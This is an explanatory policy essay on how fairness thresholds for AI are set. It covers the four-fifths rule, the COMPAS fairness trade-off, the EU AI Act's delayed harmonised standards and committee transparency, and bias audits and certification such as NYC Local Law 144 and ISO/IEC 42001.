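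The result also depends on whether a rule compares selection rates or rejection rates. Suppose a tool that screens CVs passes 90% of men and 75% of women to the next stage. The ratio of selection rates is again 0.83. But the tool rejects 10% of the men and 25% of the women, so women are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. Both comparisons are accurate, and whoever wrote the rule chose the one that makes the gap look smaller. New York City's audits of hiring tools also use ratios of selection rates.

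An employer that fails the four-fifths test hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can defend its selection method with a "validity study", which can take three forms:

- A criterion study uses data to show that people who do better on the test also do better in important parts of the job.
- A content study shows that the test consists of tasks representative of the job.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well.

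The employer should also look for an equally good method with less adverse impact. A fire service whose strength test fails the ratio might be able to keep the test if stronger recruits prove better at rescuing people. Anyone can calculate the ratio, but a validity study takes time and expertise. The agencies used the ratio to decide when an employer had to do a validity study, which is probably a large part of why the rule was workable.

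Under the guidelines, a biased AI tool can also go unnoticed. The agencies normally look first at the whole hiring process, and if it passes, they don't usually examine each stage. If an AI tool rejected far too many women but later interviews favoured those who remained, the final ratio could look fine, even though this wouldn't help the women the tool had rejected.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

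The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but other measures of fairness are also reasonable, and some can't be satisfied together. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved this in a study of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

Journalists at ProPublica had found COMPAS biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. The data supported both the disparity ProPublica reported and Northpointe's point that similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high risk did reoffend.

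Four quantities explain how. Each is a proportion within one group of defendants:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.

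ProPublica wanted the false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, and Northpointe wanted equal PPV.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high risk. The other (1 − *p*)*N* don't reoffend, and the tool wrongly labels FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of them high risk. PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, so the number of wrong labels divided by the number of correct ones must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV:

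FPR × (1 − *p*) / [(1 − FNR) × *p*] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, and the false positive rates must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
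|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The tool treats both groups the same by Northpointe's measure, but people in group A who would never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled dangerous as such people in group B.

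A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but this would make another measure unequal. The developer could label more people in group B high risk until their false positive rate also reached 30%. If the tool still caught the same number of reoffenders, the PPV for group B would fall to 50%, and a judge would have to interpret "high risk" differently for each group. Or the developer could reduce group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep PPV at 0.7. The tool would then miss 70% of the people in group A who reoffend, compared with 30% in group B.

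The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk. It also becomes less serious as predictions approach perfect accuracy, so error rates are easier to standardise for facial recognition than for forecasts of human behaviour. COMPAS met neither condition. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a higher cut-off for "high risk" than the one ProPublica used, which critics had called too low. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count only recorded reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, the difference in base rates will partly reflect policing.

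No technical standard can require both equal PPV and equal error rates for such a tool, since no product could meet it. A standards committee could allow some inequality in each, and would then have to decide how much. The committee can calculate whom each choice would harm and how much, but not whether to give more weight to a harmless defendant's interest in avoiding a false label or to a judge's interest in having the label mean the same for everyone. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

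The right choice may also depend on how a court uses the tool. Suppose a high-risk label adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who wouldn't reoffend, those in group A would serve an extra three months on average and those in group B about 1.3 months. If the label instead led to an offer of job training, group A would get more of the benefit. People who write a standard for the software alone can't know how a court will use the label.

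### What standards experts told Oxford researchers

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi of the University of Oxford asked 50 experts whether international standards could make large language models fairer. The experts included people who write standards at traditional bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), people at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. Roberts and Ziosi sought a wide range of views instead of a representative sample, partly because people who write standards have an interest in promoting them.

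The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could play some role, but many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to handle fairness. These bodies expect members to settle disagreements on technical grounds. One interviewee explained that standards bodies traditionally handle questions such as how to measure whether a device is safe, whereas with fairness the first question is "under which circumstances?"

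Some interviewees were more hopeful and thought standards could offer technical guidance without taking an ethical position. One ISO document does this by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and leaving fairness aside. That gives engineers something to measure, but they would still have to choose which kind of inaccuracy to reduce. COMPAS's accuracy, for example, was about equal for both groups by one measure and very unequal by another.

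National laws also differ. One interviewee said Britain's equality laws would make it illegal to use a standard based on the four-fifths rule there. Roberts and Ziosi don't examine this reading of the law further, but it suggests that a threshold that works in one country may be hard to turn into an international standard.

Language models also make it harder to find a measurable property, which is the first part of a requirement. A chatbot that gives career advice has no selection rate, unlike a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, so someone would have to define a biased answer before anyone could count how many the chatbot gives. Developers also update their models often, and many companies build different products on the same model. Interviewees warned that a certificate might lose its value shortly after a company received it.

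Who writes a standard matters more when the choices involve values. ISO's main AI committee has 45 participating countries, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But another said that large technology companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some of these companies also place staff on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote.

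Bringing in more outsiders can slow a committee down. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Others complained that irregular attendees reopened questions the committee had almost settled. ISO standards already take 18 to 36 months to write, so a committee that tries harder to represent everyone may finish after the models it set out to regulate have gone out of use.

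Companies also have little commercial reason to adopt fairness standards. Railway companies benefit from a common gauge because trains can't run on track of the wrong width, but a language model works equally well whether or not its developer follows a standard on bias. Interviewees therefore thought regulation or certification might be needed to get companies to adopt such standards.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should write general standards, mostly about processes and management, for problems that people already understand fairly well. Industry consortia and government AI institutes, which work faster, could supply the detailed tests. That would save time, but it wouldn't settle who decides what is fair. If a process standard required each company to choose a fairness measure and record its reasons, two companies could choose conflicting measures and both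 comply. If a consortium wrote the detailed test, it would have to choose the measure itself, possibly with even fewer outsiders involved.

The study shows what insiders think about standards, but it doesn't measure whether existing fairness standards have made any model less biased. It also seldom reports how many of the 50 insiders shared a view.

### Who should set the threshold

*Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them make choices about values under political and economic pressure. Standards appeal to governments because they seem to offer a single best way of doing something that everyone can copy. But once people recognise a standard as a set of political choices, they have less reason to accept it as the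 best way for everyone.

Later American policy has made some of these politics more visible. Abdu and Jacobs point out that America's AI Action Plan, a federal strategy, proposes using technical standards to promote free speech and "American values" as well as national security.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) accept that AI standards involve difficult trade-offs but think well-designed institutions and government support can make these trade-offs manageable. They consider standards a vital opportunity, though not a cure-all. Their view is partly compatible with Solow-Niederman's, because a standard can involve political choices and still be better than no standard.

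Security thresholds also depend on value judgements. Computer science alone can't determine the right deadline for an update. A three-day deadline would stop more attackers than a 14-day one, but updates sometimes break other software, and companies want time to test them. Whoever picks 14 days decides how many break-ins to accept in exchange for fewer breakdowns and lower costs. The company saves the money, but attackers may steal its customers' data. Someone also has to decide which updates are "critical".

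Requirements outside fairness can be vague too. Choi criticises NIST's recent risk frameworks for both software security and AI because they "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes".

However, erring on the side of caution works for patching but often doesn't for fairness. A company that doesn't know whether its regulator will choose 14 days or seven can install every update within a day and satisfy either deadline. With a tool like COMPAS, no amount of extra caution will satisfy both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's, because improving one makes the other worse. Disputes about patching are mostly about how much to spend on protection, while disputes about COMPAS are about which group should bear its mistakes.

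Whether a requirement has a safe direction doesn't depend on there being an attacker. A stronger booster seat simply protects children better. A chatbot that refuses more requests for fake bank emails stops more fraudsters but also turns away more honest customers.

The 1978 guidelines show that a government can set a usable threshold for a harm that people disagree about. Without resolving every dispute over fairness, the agencies chose a measure and a number, explained the exceptions and gave employers a way to defend themselves. Just Security describes the result as the kind of combined legal and technical work that AI regulation needs, but notes that the agencies had paper-and-pencil tests in mind and that nobody has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Showing that the threshold also reduced discrimination would require evidence about what employers did before and after 1978.

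The guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026, Justice Department lawyers advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear failing such a test will make decisions based on race to pass it. Its main example is the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal discrimination.

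The department's lawyers think courts should use unequal results only to uncover employers who probably discriminated on purpose. Under that reading, a hiring tool that rejects more women because of an accident in its training data would seldom break the law. Most cases would again depend on whether anyone meant harm, a question the Supreme Court set aside in 1971.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI tools, because the question under that law is whether a test measures what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, so proof of intent may be impossible to find.

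The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review noted that the commission had not issued a final rule. The commission's 2023 advice on applying the old rules to AI is no longer on its website. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

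None of this changes Title VII. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, an employer could face a lawsuit over a gap in selection rates that the agency no longer has a rule for measuring.

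## The European Union's attempt to write AI standards

The European Union is trying to write new standards for hiring tools and many other uses of AI, while the EEOC prepares to withdraw its numerical rule on hiring. The AI Act of 2024 states its requirements in general terms and relies on standards for most of the technical detail. A single committee is writing the Act's standards on cybersecurity, bias and risk management, so its progress is a rough test of the common claim that standards suit harms from attackers and little else. If the claim is right, the cybersecurity standard should be quicker to write and more precise than the others.

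Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee in June 2021 as Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint most of its experts.

### How the AI Act relies on standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left standards bodies to work out how products can meet them. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of products the EU already regulates and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education, public benefits and border control. The provider (the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name) must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. But the Act doesn't specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or which attacks it must withstand.

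Harmonised standards should answer such questions. Once the European Commission has requested a standard, JTC 21 writes a draft and submits it to a "public enquiry". Anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks whether the finished standard covers the Act's requirements, and cites it in the Official Journal only if it does. This citation brings the presumption of conformity into effect.

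The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats the Act's rule that systems that follow the standards are presumed to meet its requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard covers logging but not human oversight, a provider that follows it still has to prove by other means that people can oversee its system.

When the European Commission checks a finished standard, it comes close to asking whether the requirements are testable. Its checklist, described in a reply to the EU's ombudsman, says that a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests must be reproducible, and that its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. About a dozen officials applied this checklist to all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. They found problems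 with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

The committee couldn't simply adopt an existing standard either. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of risk is different. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. For example, a bank managing its own risks might worry about losing money through a faulty lending tool, but the Act requires the tool's provider to also consider the people who are refused a mortgage.

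### The missed deadlines

JTC 21 has missed two deadlines, and the EU has changed the law partly as a result. Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the deadline |
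| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the new deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes changes to its digital rules, including a delay to the high-risk duties |
| Mid-2026 | The EU adopts the delay in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" |
| October 2026 | EN 18286, on quality management, becomes the first of the requested standards to appear |
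| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems with listed purposes, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. JTC 21 was meeting in Copenhagen that week. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission used the meeting to press for the "long-overdue" standards.

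Under the original Act, the duties would have begun in August 2026 for listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The 2026 regulation cites the missing standards as one reason for the delays, so the committee's slowness has helped postpone legal protection. If an AI tool unfairly rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person can still use discrimination law, but the tool's provider will not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

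Critics of the Act dislike the delay for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

EN 18286, which sets out how a provider should organise its quality management, is the only standard to appear, and it nearly stalled. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed both tests for approval, because too few national bodies voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputes over them. Luxembourg's standards portal already listed EN 18286 as published in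 July (Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026)), three months before the date Parliament's researchers give. On either date, the committee recovered from the failed vote within nine months.

The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers how companies run themselves, whereas the Commission wanted standards that focus on products. A provider could follow it closely and still build an inaccurate hiring tool, as with any management-system standard. Even after publication, following the standard gives providers no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

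The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It directs their developers to a code of practice, but following the code cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

### Three drafts from one committee

The drafts on cybersecurity, bias and risk management are labelled "prEN", which marks a European standard still in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, publishes a short record of each project's dates and scope. The records are *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the bias draft and *AI Risk Management* (2026) for the risk-management draft.

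| | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Bias (prEN 18283) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project start | November 2024 | November 2024 | April 2024 |
| Draft issued for comment in Germany | June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| Time from start to draft | 19 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| What it sets | Criteria for judging defences against attack | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias | A process for finding, judging and reducing risks |
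| What it leaves open | Which defences suit a particular system | Partly, which biases count as unwanted | How much risk is acceptable |

All three were still in development in October 2026, and the bias draft came out for comment only the following month.

The cybersecurity draft deals with the attacks that earlier guidance describes, including poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence achieves its goal. If the criteria are good, two auditors who examine the same defence against data poisoning should reach the same conclusion. But providers need to adopt measures only "where appropriate", and the level of security depends on the circumstances and the risks. ETSI's voluntary standard on AI security leaves similar room for judgement.

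The bias draft covers bias in data and bias that arises from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. It includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification". This wording avoids a dispute over which fairness measure is correct, but it gives companies a say in what counts as a fault. Suppose a provider specifies that its hiring tool should favour applicants with no gaps in their careers. The tool then rejects more women, because women more often take time off to raise children. The provider could say that the tool works as specified. The draft also refers to the AI Act, which should limit this argument, and the draft may also cover bias that companies do not consider unwanted.

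CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version that went to public enquiry in May, is the most explicit of the drafts about what it leaves undecided. It requires providers to set "objective criteria" for the risks they will accept, but names no acceptable level. Under the draft, a provider writes a policy for setting its criteria, then identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The provider then reduces the risks, tests whether its measures work, and compares the remaining risks with the criteria. It must repeat the process throughout the system's life and keep records in a risk-management file.

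One provider of hiring tools might decide that women's selection rate must be at least 90% of men's, and another might settle for 75%. Both might conform to the standard if each justified its figure and followed the process. An auditor could check that each company had kept to its own limit, but could not use the standard to determine which limit was right. An annex covers how to set such criteria where a system interferes with fundamental rights, but CEN-CENELEC labels it "informative", which means it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

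The committee borrowed this approach from ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, so the gap is not simply a result of the difficulty of agreeing about values. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without naming a level. A single number could hardly suit both a bandage and a heart valve. For many devices, though, other standards set firm limits, such as how much electric current may leak into a patient. Regulators also have decades of experience with what manufacturers usually consider acceptable. Providers of hiring tools have no comparable limits to draw on.

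The JRC brief had anticipated some of this openness. It accepted that general standards might not be able to set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, and called instead for clear rules on how providers should choose and justify their thresholds. The risk-management draft may meet that request, but it is harder to reconcile with the Commission's demand that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices.

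### Did the security draft move faster?

The cybersecurity and bias projects started on the same date, and the cybersecurity draft came out five months before the bias draft. It also took seven months less than the risk-management draft. Both results fit the common claim, but the quality-management standard overtook all three even though it isn't mainly about attackers.

Several other things could explain the order:

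- The start dates are administrative. The Commission reviewed drafts of all the standards in February 2025, only three months after the recorded start of the cybersecurity and bias projects, so some of the work was probably older.
- Different groups wrote the drafts. The group working on bias was also writing a standard on the quality of datasets, and it reviewed both in a three-day workshop in January 2026.
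- The drafters had different material to borrow. The JRC brief expected some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards to carry over to AI, but found that international work on managing AI risks took a very different approach from the Act.
- The risk-management draft has a much wider scope. It covers health, safety and fundamental rights in every kind of high-risk system, and JTC 21 was still seeking approval for a revised scope in February 2026.
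- The categories overlap. The risk-management draft covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be intentional, so its authors had to think about attackers too.

A difference of five or seven months among only four standards is weak evidence, because one difficult meeting or one overworked editor could account for it.

There is slightly better evidence that the cybersecurity draft is firmer than the risk-management draft. Both refer to objective criteria, but the cybersecurity draft is meant to supply them, while the risk-management draft requires each provider to write its own. This evidence comes from a summary of the cybersecurity draft's scope, though, and companies will learn how precise the criteria are only when they try to apply them.

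### The radio-equipment standards

The EU's earlier security standards for simpler products also ran late. A 2022 regulation required many internet-connected devices, such as routers, baby monitors and smartwatches, to protect networks, personal data and payments. The duties were due to begin in August 2024, but the standards were not ready, so the Commission postponed the duties by a year, much as the EU later did with the AI Act.

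The Commission had requested the radio-equipment standards in August 2022. Another committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote them, and the two bodies published them as the three-part EN 18031 in August 2024. The Commission cited them in the Official Journal in January 2025, but with restrictions:

- Some clauses allowed a device to let its user go without a password. A manufacturer that makes use of this option gets no presumption of conformity.
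- For toys and childcare devices, the Commission found that some of the access controls might not keep parents in charge.
- For devices that handle money, it found the criteria for secure software updates insufficient.

A manufacturer affected by a restriction has to have an outside body assess its device.

EN 18031 missed its deadline and fell short of what the Commission wanted, even though it dealt with attacks on familiar products, a subject with decades of established security practice. JTC 21's delays are therefore weak evidence that standards can't deal with bias, because committees that need consensus among many countries and companies tend to be slow whatever the subject.

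AI seems to have slowed the work further. EN 18031 took two years from request to publication, while the AI cybersecurity standard was still unfinished more than three years after the request of May 2023. Both standards deal with attackers, so the extra time must have other causes. JTC 21 had to write roughly ten related standards at once, started before the Act was final, and had to cover attacks against which engineers have no complete defence.

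The restrictions also show how the Commission can respond to an unsatisfactory standard. It was able to reject a weak clause on passwords because the clause specified what a device was allowed to do. It could similarly accept the process in the risk-management standard but refuse a presumption of conformity to providers whose criteria were too lax. It would then need some idea of what counts as too lax, which the draft leaves open.

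### Who writes the standards

If providers and standards bodies make the choices the law leaves open, it matters who they are. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are using their position to produce light standards that could hollow out the Act, and that independent experts and civil society lack the numbers and money to resist.

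The Commission disputes that industry dominates, citing a JTC 21 survey from spring 2025 in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ partly because they classify consultants differently, since a self-employed consultant could tick "independent" on a survey and still work for technology companies. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people replied to the survey, and ETUC's newsletter warns that the answers may not be representative.

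Seats are also an imperfect measure of influence. National bodies vote on the drafts, and companies can pay people to do far more of the writing than a charity can. But an organisation for small businesses leads the group responsible for the drafts on risk management and quality management. The EU also pays for some of the participation, giving the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000 across all subjects, not just AI. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

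The Commission also argues that companies should have a central role in writing the standards, because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the results. This is a reasonable argument for including them, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk other people should bear. A company that sells hiring tools, for example, knows a great deal about its software but benefits from a lenient limit.

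Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because JTC 21 publishes neither its minutes nor a list of its members' employers. The European Commission says it has no record of those employers either. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process as transparent and points to a code of conduct that binds every participant, but that code restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part or whom they represent.

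In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this as covering standards it has already cited. It says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People can therefore read the standards once they take effect, but have much less chance of finding out who argued for them.

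Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) gives the outcome, dated 25 November. Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the request under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman's announcement, 2026).

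The Commission has already rejected the complainant's main proposal, which was to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission says this would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That objection hardly applies to a rule that members only disclose their conflicts. JTC 21 could publish its members' employers and clients without excluding anyone, although some members might choose to leave.

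### The committee's defence

CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. They mention a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but anyone who first sees a draft at the enquiry sees it after the committee has made most of its choices.

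The failed vote on EN 18286 is better evidence for the committee's process. National bodies refused to approve the draft even though it was already months late and the Commission was pressing for results, so the enquiry is more than a formality.

Wide participation also helps to explain the slow pace. The JRC brief points out that a standard needs the consensus of many stakeholders, and that the Commission had asked for broad involvement. Members of JTC 21 often struggled to agree even on what each standard should cover. A smaller committee might have met the deadline, but it would probably have had fewer of the people Corporate Europe Observatory wants included. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to save time. One lets a draft go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote, which gives national bodies one fewer chance to stop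 a poor standard.

If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### How providers fill the gap

Companies have to build their systems while they wait for the standards. Just Security argues that these providers are setting standards themselves, whether or not they mean to. A provider needs a definition of adequate accuracy or oversight to document its system. If none has been published, it has to write one, and courts may later judge the system by that definition, as with the company paperwork in the hiring and benefits cases.

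The article gives an example of a choice the Act leaves open. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust, secure and open to human oversight, but the most accurate system might be one that people can't effectively oversee. Without a standard, each provider decides how much accuracy to give up for oversight, and has a commercial reason to choose the answer that suits its product.

The article acknowledges that providers take a risk in doing this, because a court may later reject their definitions. Some would presumably prefer a published standard, since a presumption of conformity would protect them. The delay can therefore hurt industry as well as help it, although companies that expect strict standards have less reason to hurry.

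Just Security treats the problem as a gap that standards should fill, but the draft risk-management standard would leave much of that gap open. It would still let providers decide how much risk is acceptable. If the Commission cited the standard without restrictions, the limit a provider set for itself could even help it earn a presumption of conformity.

The draft would still improve on the current situation. A provider would have to write down its limit, justify it and test its system against it. A regulator could then compare the limits of ten hiring tools and ask why one company tolerates twice the disparity the others do. If someone outside the companies reads the files, such comparisons might over time produce the shared expectations that medical-device regulators already have.

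## Checking compliance with certificates and audits

A regulator who reads a provider's risk file can find out what limits the company set and whether it kept to them. The file is weaker evidence about how the AI system treats people. An outside check can establish three different things:

- A process exists. An auditor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what its documents describe.
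- A product passed a test. A laboratory runs the system on chosen data and compares the result with a threshold.
- Outcomes are acceptable. Someone collects records of what happened to the people the system judged, and compares them with a limit that somebody has set.

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past mortgages to decide which new applicants to approve. The model treats part-time work as a sign of risk, even for people who have never missed a payment, and women work part-time more often than men. It approves 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.7.

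The three checks could produce different results for this model. A process auditor may find that the bank has a policy on bias and follows it. A laboratory may find that the model predicts repayment accurately. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the laboratory can't count the rejected women who would have repaid. Someone who compared approval rates would see the gap, but would still have to decide whether it was justified.

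### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. It divides the work into four functions, and the bank could carry out all four and still launch the model:

| Function | What the framework asks for | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, clear responsibilities and a decision on how much risk to tolerate | Writes a policy that tolerates gaps in approval rates if there is a business reason |
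| Map | A description of the system's purpose, its setting and the people it might harm | Lists unfair rejection of women as a possible harm |
| Measure | Tests for the risks it has mapped, including bias, and a record of the results | Records that women's approval rate is 70% of men's |
| Manage | A decision on whether to go ahead, and a plan for the most serious risks | Attributes the gap to credit risk, plans a review in a year and launches |

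The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so it doesn't rule out the bank's decision. Following it might still help, because a conscientious bank would probably notice the problem when it measured the gap, and a careless one would at least leave a record that a court could read later. But NIST doesn't certify companies, so a claim to follow the framework usually rests on the company's own assessment or a consultant's.

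### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

An outside body can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. To qualify, the company must define which activities its management system covers, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must state which it has adopted and explain why it left out the others.

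The bank could get this certificate in two ways without fixing its model. It could limit the certificate to its customer-service chatbot, and few mortgage applicants would check what the certificate covers. Or it could include the mortgage model and show the auditor an assessment that reports the ratio of 0.7, signed by a manager who accepts the risk. The auditor might question the manager's reasoning, but the standard sets no minimum ratio. EN 18286, the EU's new quality-management standard, has the same limitation.

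ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, applies to the bodies that issue the certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems by covering what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. An auditor who understands machine learning is more likely to notice that the bank tested its model only on people it had lent to. However, the auditor still judges the management system, not the model, and the bank still chooses and pays the certifier.

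No published evidence seems to show that organisations cause less harm after they adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A useful study would compare the change in lenders' approval gaps after certification with the change at lenders that never sought it. Simply comparing certified and uncertified lenders would have the same weakness as the Cyber Essentials insurance figures, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

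### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make audits measure outcomes more directly. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

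The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool passes or rejects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores candidates instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median.

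Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's own rules include an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, so their impact ratio is 0.33. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might still lose a discrimination case. (The example has only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain some of the gap.)

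### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore isn't covered, but one that gives the score 51% of the weight is. Two employers that use identical software can have different duties, depending on weights that applicants can't see.

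For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for the required documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023. Of these, 18 had posted audits, 13 had posted notices, and only 11 had posted both.

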